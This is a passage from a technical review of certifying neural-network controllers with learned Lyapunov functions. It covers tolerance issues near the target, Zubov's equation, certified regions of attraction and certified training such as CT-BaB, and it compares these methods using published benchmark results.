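Some violations near the target come from how V is defined. Li and colleagues pass a network's output through a sigmoid, which keeps V strictly between 0 and 1 but does not force its minimum to be at the target. If the minimum is slightly to one side, a trajectory that starts there and converges to the target must end at a higher V than it started. No controller can avoid such violations, so c₁ must be larger than the value of V at the target.

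Hu and colleagues subtract the network's value at the target, which makes V zero there but not necessarily positive nearby. If the network is smooth and its slope at the target is not exactly zero, V is negative on one side of the target. Training on samples is unlikely to make the slope exactly zero.

The candidates of Yang and colleagues described earlier avoid both problems, as does the PLNet of Ledesma Martin and Pauli. PLNet is half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where G is a network built so that it never shrinks the distance between two states by more than a fixed factor. G(x) can therefore equal G(0) only at x = 0. These forms place the minimum of V at the target, but the decrease in V still vanishes there, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli still exclude a neighbourhood.

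### A separate certificate from the linearised system

Proving asymptotic stability requires comparing the decrease in V with V itself. In the example, F is −0.09 times V at every state, including those near zero. Numerical bounds on F don't preserve this ratio, but a calculation with the linearised closed loop does.

For the pendulum with the linear controller and the quadratic V, for example, one step multiplies √V by at most 0.942 if θ replaces sin θ in the model. The error from this replacement is at most |θ|³/6, which adds at most 0.27 θ²√V to √V at the next state. So for tilts up to 0.15 radians, as long as the motor does not reach its limit, each step multiplies √V by at most 0.948 and V drops by at least 10%. Every term is proportional to √V, so the argument holds arbitrarily close to the target.

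Here the inner and outer proofs could use the same V. When V is a neural network, the inner proof usually needs a function of its own, and someone has to show that the two proofs fit together. Hu and colleagues do this in continuous time. They scale the state so that each coordinate of the box runs from −1 to 1, call the scaled state z, and use dReal to check everything outside a ball of radius σ. Inside, they write

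rate of change of z = A z + r(z),

where A is the matrix of slopes at the target and r is a remainder that shrinks with the square of the distance. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, there is a quadratic function W(z) = zᵀPz, positive away from the target, that decreases under the linear part. Including the remainder, they obtain

slope of W ≤ −(q − K‖z‖) ‖z‖²,

where q is a positive number computed from A and P, and K depends on P and on how strongly the closed loop curves. W therefore decreases at every state within σ_loc = q/K of the target, other than the target itself.

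It is not enough for σ to be smaller than σ_loc. W decreases, but the distance from the target may grow for a while, so a trajectory could leave the ball of radius σ_loc before it converges. What it cannot leave is a sublevel set of W that fits inside that ball. Let p_min and p_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, so that W(z) lies between p_min‖z‖² and p_max‖z‖². The set where W ≤ p_min σ_loc² fits inside the larger ball. On the ball of radius σ, W is at most p_max σ². The smaller ball therefore lies inside the sublevel set if

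p_max σ² < p_min σ_loc², or σ < σ_loc √(p_min / p_max).

If p_max is ten times p_min, σ must be less than about a third of σ_loc. When the condition holds, the outer proof shows that each trajectory reaches a set, and the inner proof shows that trajectories from that set reach the target.

Hu and colleagues apply this to the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three state variables, and to an iron ball held up by an electromagnet. For the Lorenz system, the excluded radius is 0.1 and the joining condition allows a radius of up to 0.8277. For the iron ball, the excluded radius is 0.04 and the limit is 0.0617.

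The inner proofs are less rigorous than the outer ones. Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature as the largest value among sampled states, which can miss the true maximum. They also sample only within the ball of radius σ, although the inequality for W must hold throughout a sublevel set that generally extends beyond it. A verifier that can bound second derivatives over a ball containing that set could in principle close both gaps.

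Linearisation also requires the closed loop to be smooth at the target. Hu and colleagues use tanh, which is smooth. Wu and colleagues suggest a ReLU network without bias terms when the correct command at the target is zero, since such a network always outputs zero there. But all its kinks pass through the target, so the matrix A generally does not exist.

### Numerical tolerances

Another remedy is to keep the whole box and relax the inequality slightly, as Dai and colleagues did and as Li and colleagues do in the tutorial. The tutorial's software accepts only strict inequalities, and F < 0 is false at the target for any controller, so the code checks F < 0.000001 instead, with κ = 0.1.

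V can then stop falling once κV(x) is as small as the tolerance. Applying the relaxed inequality repeatedly, and assuming that the trajectory stays in the box, gives

V(xₜ) ≤ 0.9ᵗ V(x₀) + 0.00001,

where the last number is the tolerance divided by κ. For the pendulum's quadratic V, trajectories end up within about 0.0065 of the target. This is practical stability again. The shifted example, g(x) = 0.9x + 0.0003, meets the relaxed inequality at every state and still converges to 0.003.

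The conclusion depends on κ. The tutorial introduces the idea with a simplified inequality that omits κ, V(g(x)) − V(x) < ε. A plant that never moves satisfies this inequality, and so does one in which V increases forever by less than ε per step. The scale of V also matters, because if V is below one millionth at every state the closed loop visits, the relaxed condition holds regardless of what the controller does.

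### Controllers that miss the intended equilibrium

All of these convergence arguments depend on the closed loop staying at the target once it arrives, so the controller must output exactly u\* at x\*. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods for continuous-time systems did not ensure this.

The published code for Chang and colleagues' method used a controller without bias terms, which always outputs zero at the origin. Zero is correct for the pendulum but wrong for a vehicle following a circular path, because a vehicle with its wheels straight leaves the circle. Li and colleagues found no step in a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab that made the controller output the command needed to hold the plant at equilibrium. None of the trained controllers released by the method's developers met this condition. At the origin, where the output should be zero, the controller for the double integrator,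 a plant whose command sets its acceleration, output 0.3733, and the one for the Van der Pol oscillator output −0.0633.

In each case the origin was not an equilibrium, so no trajectory could converge to it as claimed. A check that excludes the neighbourhood can miss this error, as the shifted example shows. Evaluating the controller once at the target would reveal it.

The formula can also rule out the error in advance. Yang and colleagues do this with the subtraction described earlier, and Li and colleagues put the same subtraction inside a tanh function scaled to the motor's limit.

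## Why the certified region is smaller than the region of attraction

A controller that holds the target exactly, and whose proof has succeeded, usually recovers the plant from more starting states than the proof covers. The missing states drop out in three steps, which separate four regions:

- The region of attraction depends only on the plant and the controller.
- The largest region that V can certify is its largest sublevel set in which V decreases by the required factor at every state. This also depends on V and κ.
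- The largest region that V can certify inside the box B is S for the highest threshold at which the condition on the box is true.
- The certified region is S for the highest threshold that the verifier proved before it ran out of time.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, use a closed loop with one state variable for which all four are easy to compute:

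rate of change of x = −x + x³.

The system has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The state moves towards 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1, and away from 0 outside that interval. Take V(x) = x² and require it to decay at a rate of at least κ = 0.2 per second. The time derivative of V along the motion is −2x²(1 − x²), which is at most −0.2x² only where x² ≤ 0.9. Suppose the box runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and the verifier's last successful run had ρ = 0.78.

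| Region | States |
|---|---|
| Region of attraction | −1 to 1 |
| Certifiable with V = x² and κ = 0.2 | −0.949 to 0.949 |
| Certifiable inside the box | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| Certified | −0.883 to 0.883 |

A complete verifier can remove only the last loss. With more time, it could prove thresholds closer and closer to the highest valid one, as long as the condition holds with a positive margin. It cannot certify x = 0.96 with this V and κ, however long it runs, because the condition is false there. It also cannot certify x = 0.92, because that point is outside the box the user chose.

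The box does not always shrink the region. If the states where V fails to decrease all lie outside B, the threshold inside B can be higher than the threshold for the whole state space. S may then include states that are outside the plain sublevel set.

Whenever κ is positive and the region of attraction has a boundary, the certified region must stop short of that boundary. The rate κ limits how long any trajectory from the certified region can take to come within a given distance of the target, but this time grows without limit as the starting point approaches the boundary. In the example, reaching 0.5 takes 1.3 seconds from 0.9, 3.7 seconds from 0.999 and 7.1 seconds from 0.999999. A larger κ makes the certified region stop farther from the boundary.

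### A stable loop with a refuted certificate

The choice of V can cost far more than a strip near the boundary. Consider a closed loop in discrete time with two state variables:

next x₁ = 0.5 x₁ + 2 x₂

next x₂ = 0.5 x₂.

After t steps from (x₁, x₂), the state is (0.5ᵗ(x₁ + 4t x₂), 0.5ᵗx₂). The factor 0.5ᵗ shrinks faster than 4t grows, so every trajectory converges to the origin and the region of attraction is the whole plane.

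Suppose training has produced V(x) = x₁² + x₂². The table shows the trajectory from the state (0, 1) and includes a second candidate for comparison.

| Step | State | x₁² + x₂² | x₁² + 8x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 6.00 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 2.27 | 2.38 |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.03125) | 0.39 | 0.40 |

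From any state (0, s) with s ≠ 0, the first candidate V rises from s² to 4.25s² on the first step, so a complete verifier will correctly return "falsified". Lowering the threshold does not help, because every sublevel set of V contains such states. The certified region is therefore empty, even though every state in the plane converges.

With V(x) = x₁² + 8x₂², the drop in one step is

V(x) − V(g(x)) = 0.25 x₁² + 2 (x₂ − 0.5 x₁)²,

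which is positive everywhere except at the origin. This candidate proves that the same loop is stable from every state. Its guaranteed drop is only 6.7% per step, so a verifier would still refute it if the user asked for κ = 0.1. Raising the weight on x₂² from 8 to 16 increases the guaranteed drop to about 34%, and the proof then succeeds for κ = 0.1 too.

"Falsified" therefore applies to the combination of controller, V, κ, ρ and B. To check whether the controller is at fault, a designer can simulate the loop from the counterexample. If the trajectory settles somewhere other than the equilibrium, the convergence claim was false and the controller or the threshold has to change. If it converges, as it does from (0, 1), the designer can keep the controller and train a new V.

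"Unknown" says less, because the condition itself may be true. Neither answer shows that the controller is unstable.

Liu and colleagues found a similar case in an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, a benchmark they note many papers have used to compare certified regions. In their version, the motor has no torque limit, and the solver dReal confirmed in less than a millisecond that a quadratic V proves convergence from every state. Their test splits the closed loop into its linear part and a remainder, then checks that the remainder's slopes are too small to cancel the decrease in V under the linear part. The sine's slope differs from 1 by at most 2, so the test covers all angles at once. Since this loop converges from every state, any bound on its certified region comes from the certificate and the box.

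### Converse theorems

Under mild conditions, every stable loop has a Lyapunov function. Results of this kind are called converse theorems because Lyapunov's own theorem infers stability from the existence of the function. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) surveys them, and Bof and colleagues prove that, in discrete time, a Lyapunov function exists near any exponentially stable equilibrium.

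The usual construction adds up the squared distance from the target along the whole future trajectory:

V(x) = ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² + …, with x₀ = x.

Starting one step later removes the first term and changes nothing else, so V falls by exactly ‖x‖² at each step. For the linear loop above, the sum works out to about

V(x) = 1.33 x₁² + 3.56 x₁x₂ + 13.19 x₂².

It is 13.19 at (0, 1) and 12.19 at the next state, (2, 0.5), a drop of 1, as the formula requires.

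For a neural controller the sum has no closed form, and computing it exactly would mean solving for trajectories over unlimited time, which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. Converse theorems also give no information about the size or form of the network needed to represent V. They do show that when no certificate is found for a stable loop, the cause is the chosen family of functions or the search through it.

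In discrete time, the region of attraction can have a shape that common Lyapunov candidates cannot match. *Methods for determination and approximation of domains of attraction* notes that it may consist of separate pieces, which is impossible in continuous time. For example, let g(x) = x²(3 − x), with the target at 0. The state 3 maps to 0 in one step, and nearby states land close to 0 and then converge to it. But 0.382, which lies between 0 and 3, is a fixed point. The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are intervals, so V can't certify the states near 3 without also including 0.382, where it does not decrease.

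### Zubov's equation

A Lyapunov inequality has many solutions, most of which certify only part of the region of attraction. In continuous time, an equation due to the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov picks out a function that marks the whole region. Liu and colleagues derive it from the continuous version of the sum above,

V(x) = the integral over all future time of ω(x(t)),

where ω is a chosen function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, such as the squared distance. Under their assumptions, the integral is finite exactly when the trajectory from x converges. It grows without limit as x approaches the boundary of the region.

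A function that becomes infinite is awkward to represent, so the next step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

W(x) = 1 − e^(−αV(x)), with W(x) = 1 wherever V is infinite.

Here α is a positive constant. The region of attraction is then the set where W(x) < 1. Inside it, V falls at the rate ω(x), and the chain rule gives Zubov's equation:

slope of W along the motion = −α ω(x) (1 − W(x)).

Zubov's theorem gives the converse. Suppose W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in an open set, approaches 1 at the edge of the set and satisfies the equation inside the set. Then, under some technical conditions, the set is exactly the region of attraction.

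For the loop ẋ = −x + x³ and ω(x) = x², the integral is V(x) = −½ ln(1 − x²). It is 0.83 at x = 0.9, 3.1 at x = 0.999 and infinite at x = 1. Choosing α = 2 gives W(x) = x², so the function in the first example was already a solution of Zubov's equation. It failed to certify everything between −1 and 1 only because a fixed rate κ was required.

Few plants allow such a calculation, so Liu and colleagues train a network to approximate W. Their loss has three parts:

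- the squared error in Zubov's equation at random states,
- the squared error in W at the edge of the training domain, and
- where available, the squared difference from values of W computed by simulating trajectories.

Li and colleagues use the same idea to train the controller and V together. To avoid simulating until convergence, they simulate for a short time, as little as 0.01 seconds, and use the network's own value at the final state in place of the rest of the integral.

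Training makes the network's errors small at sampled states but cannot make them zero everywhere. These errors matter most near the boundary, where the factor 1 − W makes the true slope of W along trajectories shrink to zero. In the scalar example, this slope is −0.039 at x = 0.99 and −0.004 at x = 0.999. If a network's slope were too high by 0.01 everywhere, W would appear to rise at every state beyond about 0.9975, and the proof would have to use a threshold below 1. W can also be infinitely steep in x at the boundary, as it is in this example when α = 1, and a small network with moderate weights cannot reproduce that.

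Liu and colleagues prove that a sequence of suitably smooth approximations converges to W as their errors in the equation and on the boundary go to zero. Kang, Sun and Xu (2021) show in *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation* that, for power systems, a network with n neurons can keep the error within a bound proportional to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many neurons. They trained such a network for a model of the New England grid with ten generators. But the theorem guarantees only that a good network exists, and doesn't bound the error of the one they trained.

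*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) develops a version of Zubov's equation for discrete-time plants with forbidden states. It also concludes that the network's estimate needs separate verification before anyone can rely on it.

Liu and colleagues' *LyZNet* (2024) did this with dReal after training. They tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time. Its region of attraction lies inside a closed curve, so they could report the certified area as a share of the true area and compare it with the share from a polynomial V of degree six. The parameter μ controls how abruptly the oscillator's speed changes.

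| Plant | Highest proved threshold for W | Share certified, network | Share certified, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.898 | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.640 | 85.1% | 70.9% |

An exact solution would have allowed every threshold below 1. The network's advantage is slight on the easier plant and substantial on the harder one, where the network still lost 15% of the region. The figures do not separate the loss due to the network's error from the loss due to what dReal failed to prove. Liu and colleagues describe the two as linked, since a larger network can approximate W more closely but takes longer to verify. They used two hidden layers of 30 neurons for most examples because dReal could verify networks of that size.

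### Enlarging the box without retraining

The loss due to the box is easier to recover, because the user can choose a larger box. The pendulum's usual box has an area of 576, so no proof inside it can certify a larger region. Li and colleagues widened the box during training and certified an average area of 2,947 for the pendulum with the stronger of their two motors. Their controller was also different, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the larger box.

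Ledesma Martin and Pauli provide a cleaner measurement because they enlarge the box after training. They verify successive square rings around it until one fails or the box reaches a preset size, then apply the two-step method to the largest verified box. The region of attraction stays the same, so all of the gain in the certified region comes from the proof.

The table gives the mean certified area before and after expansion, using the same five runs per form of V as the earlier count of training rounds. The one failed run, for the convex network with the squared-distance term on the pendulum, counts as zero. The original box for path tracking runs from −3 to 3.

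| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic function | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network plus a sum of absolute values | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Convex network plus a squared-distance term | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
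| Ordinary network, made positive, plus a sum of absolute values | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

For the PLNet on the pendulum, the original box had kept at least 84% of the region of attraction out of the certified region. The half-width of the verified box rose from 12 to an average of 28.2, against a preset limit of 30. The averages for the quadratic function are consistent with four runs reaching this limit and one stopping at 16, so a higher limit might have allowed a larger region in most runs.

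On path tracking, the plain quadratic function ended with the larger verified box. The PLNet started slightly ahead, but its box grew only from 3 to 4 on average, while the quadratic function's grew to 6.4. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic function generalises better outside the training region for this plant. This is plausible because training shaped the networks only in and around the original box, whereas a quadratic function has the same bowl shape at any distance. On the pendulum, however, the PLNet also extended well past its training data, so the result depends on the plant.

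The shape of V also determines how much of a square box a sublevel set can fill. The PLNet's built-in limits keep each sublevel set between two circles, and the designer chooses the ratio of their radii. In single runs on the pendulum, a ratio of 2 gave an expanded area of 1,511, compared with 232 for a ratio of 32. Rounder sets fill more of the box, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli caution that overly tight limits may prevent the network from fitting any valid V.

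Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure probably stops too soon in some runs. Like any two-step method, it can fail because of a state in a corner of the box, even if the final sublevel set would not include that state. They also move all four sides of the box out by the same fixed step, and suggest that uneven or adaptive steps could certify more.

If the region of attraction is unbounded, no box can contain it. According to *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023), one cannot hope to approximate the whole region in that case, but verified regions inside it are still possible.

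### Certificates that replace the network by constraints

Another family of methods can prove stability over the whole state space, not just inside a box. These methods replace the network with a set of constraints that it satisfies, rather than examining it piece by piece, and prove stability for every controller that meets those constraints. If an unstable controller also meets them, the proof fails even when the real controller is stable. This is an additional limitation that more computing time can't remove, so the methods are incomplete.

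Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, apply the idea to linear plants after training. Take a ReLU neuron with input z and output η. Its output always lies between 0 and z, so

η (z − η) ≥ 0.

With a quadratic V, they look for non-negative weights λᵢ such that, for all states x and all neuron outputs ηᵢ,

V(next x) − (1 − κ) V(x) + 2 Σ λᵢ ηᵢ (zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0.

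For the real network the sum is never negative, so V must fall by the required factor. The left-hand side is quadratic in x and the ηᵢ, so requiring it to be non-positive everywhere gives a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns. Standard convex optimisation finds V and the weights together, with no branching.

The constraint leaves out much of the ReLU's behavior. It allows η = 0 for every input, and if all the neurons output zero, so does a bias-free controller without a separate linear term. The inequality then requires V to decrease for the uncontrolled plant. This is impossible for a plant that is unstable without control, such as a linear model of the upright pendulum, so the LMI rejects every such ReLU controller, however well it performs. Calafiore and El Ghaoui acknowledge that their conditions can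 be too strict for ReLUs on unstable plants.

Their own unstable example uses a leaky ReLU, which halves negative inputs. For an input z, its output lies between z/2 and z, which excludes the controller that does nothing. The certificate succeeds, and it bounds a running cost of the state and the command by 1.3006 times the squared initial state. The loop is simple enough to solve by hand, which gives an exact factor of 1.0744, so the bound is 21% too high.

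In return, the proof covers every starting state, with no excluded neighbourhood around the target, because its quadratic inequality holds everywhere, including arbitrarily close to zero. It also covers every other activation function that satisfies the same constraints.

Sum-of-squares methods describe the network more accurately. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use three polynomial constraints for a ReLU:

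η ≥ 0, η − z ≥ 0, η (η − z) = 0.

Only the true output satisfies all three, so this step loses nothing. The method then tries to show that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials, with extra terms for the constraints. This step can fail even when the inequality is true, because an optimiser can search for such a form efficiently only if the degree is limited, and the inequality may have no proof of that degree. We should expect some incompleteness from any fast method, since Detailleur and colleagues cite a proof that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a network with one neuron.

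The plant must also be polynomial, or polynomial constraints must enclose it. Yang and colleagues observe that these methods cannot handle their quadrotor's lidar model, which is not polynomial.

A sum-of-squares search can also recover part of the loss due to V, because it chooses V after training, when the controller's weights are fixed. Earlier versions used a set of states fixed in advance and had no systematic way to enlarge it. Detailleur and colleagues include the set in the search. They start from a small invariant set obtained from the linearised loop, then alternate between raising its threshold and changing its shape, under constraints that prevent it from shrinking.

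The test used an unstable linear plant with a limited actuator and a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons each. The network imitated a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The search ended after seven rounds. The certified region was smaller than the set of states for which the optimisation problem has a solution, but it included some states outside that set.

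## Training on the verifier's own bounds

A verifier with more time can certify a larger region, but this may take hours or days. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 1.1 hours to verify the planar quadrotor of Yang and colleagues, and 8.9 hours to verify the version that senses its surroundings by lidar. In both cases, gradient search had already stopped finding counterexamples. The quadrotor controller in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also passed a strong gradient search, but verifying even the thin shell described earlier took about 58 hours.

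Shi and colleagues attribute this to the way such networks are trained. Training on counterexamples lowers the violation at individual states, but verification requires a low bound on the violation over whole boxes of states, and nothing in the training makes that bound tight. This is the main objection to keeping training and verification strictly separate.

### Why a true condition can have loose bounds

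Return to the plant whose next state is x + 0.1u, with V(x) = x², κ = 0.1 and the interval from 0.5 to 1. The command u = −x gives g(x) = 0.9x, as before. Now add two neurons that cancel each other:

u = −x + c ReLU(x − 0.75) − c ReLU(x − 0.75).

The command is still −x for any value of c. The violation at each state doesn't depend on c either, so its gradient with respect to c is zero, and training on counterexamples leaves c at its initial value.

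The verifier bounds the two neurons separately. On this interval, the input to each runs from −0.25 to 0.25. To bound the command from above, the verifier uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second. Even with the best slopes, these lines are 0.125 apart, so the verifier can prove only that the next state lies within 0.0125c of 0.9x. If all its other bounds are exact, the interval passes for c = 1. For c = 4.8, the bound on the violation is 0.036 and the interval fails, although the controller behaves exactly as it does for c = 1.

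One split at 0.75 is enough for this example, because each neuron's input then has a fixed sign on each side of it. A trained network may contain many partial cancellations spread across a space of six or eight variables, and resolving them takes many more splits.

Certified training minimises the bound instead of the violation. In the example, the bound rises with c, so gradient descent reduces c. The method works only if the bound has a gradient with respect to the weights. The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains that linear bound propagation consists of standard tensor operations such as matrix multiplication, so ordinary training software can differentiate it. The tutorial counts this as a practical advantage over solvers like dReal.

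### How CT-BaB works

Certified training was first developed mainly for classifiers, where each bound covers a small neighbourhood of one training example. A stability proof must cover the whole region of interest B, and a single bound over all of B is far too loose to guide training. Shi and colleagues therefore split B during training. They call the method CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound) and published its final version in June 2026.

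The violation function v(x) is almost the same as Yang and colleagues'. It is positive only at states below the threshold from which the next step either fails to lower V by the required factor or leaves B. For each box b, linear bound propagation computes an upper bound v̄(b) on v(x) over all states in b.

The loss is

average over all boxes of [ max(0, v̄(b) + ε) + λ max(0, v(x_b) + ε) ] + region term,

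where x_b is the worst state that gradient search finds in the box, and ε and λ are both 0.0001. The first part is the certified bound with a small margin. The second is the familiar counterexample loss, which Shi and colleagues keep because it removes most real violations quickly and lets the first part concentrate on making the result provable.

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Cut B into a regular grid with roughly as many boxes as one training batch, which holds 30,000.
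2. Compute the bounds batch by batch, and adjust the weights of the controller and V by gradient descent.
3. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box whose bound is still positive, and put the two halves in its place.
4. Repeat with the larger collection. A box that passed earlier may fail again when the weights change, in which case it is split too.

Every box counts equally in the average, whatever its size, so a part of B that has been cut into many small boxes carries more weight in the loss. Training therefore concentrates on the regions that are hardest to verify.

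CT-BaB chooses which side of a failed box to halve by trying each one and keeping the cut with the lowest total loss for the two halves. Suppose that halving the range of angles gives losses of 0.10 and 0, while halving the range of velocities gives 0.12 and 0.09. CT-BaB cuts the angles, because their total is 0.10 and the total for the velocities is 0.21. With eight state variables, it evaluates 16 half-boxes for each failure, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. For the lidar quadrotor, the collection grew from 44,032 boxes to about 20 million.

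The region term keeps the certified region from collapsing. Shi and colleagues fix ρ at 1 and draw random states x₁, …, xₙ from B. If fewer than a chosen fraction of them lie below the threshold, the loss gains

(0.1 / n) Σ max(0, V(xᵢ) − ρ + ε).

Otherwise the term is zero. (The printed formula has V + ρ − ε, but this report follows the text beside it, which describes a penalty on states where V exceeds ρ − ε.) The chosen fraction is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tune for each system. It is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the pendulum and path tracking, and 0.1 for the others. CT-BaB doesn't need the kind of candidate states that Yang and colleagues use.

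When training ends, up to 6% of the boxes may still fail, and the final verifier has to split these further. By default, alpha-beta-CROWN would start again from B and probably split it differently. Shi and colleagues modified it to load the boxes from training instead. As long as the boxes together cover B, this doesn't weaken the proof, because the verifier computes its own bound for every box.

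### CT-BaB compared with counterexample training

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods on five systems for which both training and verification times are available. The table gives verification times and the volumes of the certified regions.

| System | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, CT-BaB | Time, CT-BaB with exported boxes | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
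| Pendulum, strong motor | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 |
| Path tracking, higher steering limit | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the quadrotor with full measurements, verification was 80 times faster and the region was 16 times larger. Most of the speedup came from the network itself, since verification took only 144 seconds even without the exported boxes.

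For the lidar quadrotor, however, certified training alone did not make the network quick to verify. The quadrotor's region was 164 times larger, but the proof took 0.8 hours only because the verifier could reuse the splitting done in training. Without the exported boxes, the check was still unfinished after 12 hours.

Certified training also takes longer on the larger systems, and this has to be set against the faster check.

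| System | Training, Yang and colleagues | Training, CT-BaB | Total, Yang and colleagues | Total, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, angle only | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking, higher steering limit | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
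| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 9.02 h | 2.8 h |

On the planar quadrotor, CT-BaB took longer in total than the method of Yang and colleagues, but it certified a much larger region. Running the verifier a second time, for example to try a higher threshold, would add about an hour for Yang and colleagues' network and less than a minute for the CT-BaB network, which would make CT-BaB faster in total. On the lidar quadrotor, CT-BaB was about three times faster in total.

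CT-BaB changes both the region term and the loss, so both may have contributed to the larger regions. The two papers also list different boxes for the planar quadrotor, with a tilt limit of 90 degrees in one and 180 in the other. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 16, since it only doubles the volume of the box. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that certified training made a planar quadrotor 5 times faster to verify, which matches neither the 80-fold speedup in the table nor the 27-fold speedup without exported boxes. The tutorial doesn't describe the runs behind its figure.

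CT-BaB also produced a verified controller for the planar vertical-takeoff aircraft, for which Wu and colleagues' corrected code could not finish training.

### Reading volumes in many dimensions

A region's volume grows very quickly with its width when there are many state variables. The lidar quadrotor has eight, so its 164-fold gain in volume is equivalent to making the region about 1.9 times as wide in every dimension. The 16-fold gain on the other quadrotor, which has six, corresponds to a factor of about 1.6, and the doubled area on the pendulum to about 1.4. Measured by width, the gains on the three systems are much closer than the volumes suggest.

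The share of the box that a region fills can instead make the region look too small. V is quadratic for the lidar quadrotor, so its sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. The quadrotor's box has a volume of about 0.001, so the larger region fills about 0.1% of it, and the region of Yang and colleagues fills about seven millionths.

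If both certified regions were ellipsoids with the same proportions as the box, the larger would reach 72% of the way to each side and the smaller 38%. With every other variable at zero, the larger would allow an initial tilt of about 26 degrees and the smaller about 14. These angles only give a sense of scale, because the real regions may be slanted or cut off by the box. By this estimate, the improvement is useful but far smaller than "164 times" suggests.

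The region term also missed its 10% target on the quadrotors. It was set to stay active until 10% of random states lay below the threshold, but the finished regions fill about 1% and 0.1% of their boxes. The term must still have been active when training stopped, so the size of the region was limited by how well training could satisfy the condition rather than by the 10% target.

### Reruns with different seeds

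One successful run is weak evidence of how often a method works. In their 2025 paper on two-stage training, Li and colleagues ran both methods five times on each system, with different random seeds. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded and the mean and standard deviation of the regions' volumes.

| System | Success, Yang and colleagues | Success, CT-BaB | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, CT-BaB |
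|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 80% | 80% | 1.4 ± 1.6 | 20.2 ± 18.3 |
| Double integrator | 60% | 60% | 18.2 ± 16.2 | 130.3 ± 3.9 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 100% | 80% | 70.6 ± 12.2 | 487.5 ± 58.5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 60% | 40% | 217.3 ± 6.1 | 306.3 ± 48.7 |
| Path tracking, higher steering limit | 100% | 60% | 24.1 ± 0.3 | 15.3 ± 8.9 |
| Path tracking, lower steering limit | 100% | 100% | 14.9 ± 0.2 | 12.5 ± 6.5 |
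| Cart-pole | not run | 20% | not run | 0.93 |
| Vertical-takeoff aircraft | not run | 80% | not run | 49.9 ± 3.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 100% | 80% | 2.3 ± 0.5 | 44.5 ± 18.4 |

The reruns confirm the large gain on the planar quadrotor, where the mean region was 19 times larger with CT-BaB. They reverse the original result on path tracking, where Yang and colleagues' regions were larger on average and varied much less. The reruns did not include the lidar quadrotor, so the original experiment is still the only evidence for the 164-fold gain.

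CT-BaB did not succeed more often than the other method on any of the seven systems where both ran. Overall, it succeeded in 25 of 35 runs, compared with 30 of 35 for the other method. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the rates for single systems are even more uncertain. On the cart-pole, CT-BaB succeeded in one of five runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. If the true rate were 20%, a designer would need five attempts on average to get a verified controller. Shi and colleagues report 48.7 minutes of training for this system, so five attempts would take about four hours.

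Reruns by the developers of a competing method also call for some caution. *CTBench*, a benchmark for certified training, finds that published comparisons often use poorly tuned settings, and that almost all the methods it covers improve on their reported results when tuned properly. Li and colleagues were unlikely to misunderstand CT-BaB, since two of them, Haoyu Li and Huan Zhang, co-wrote the CT-BaB paper. But they tested the 2024 version, and the final version may be more reliable.

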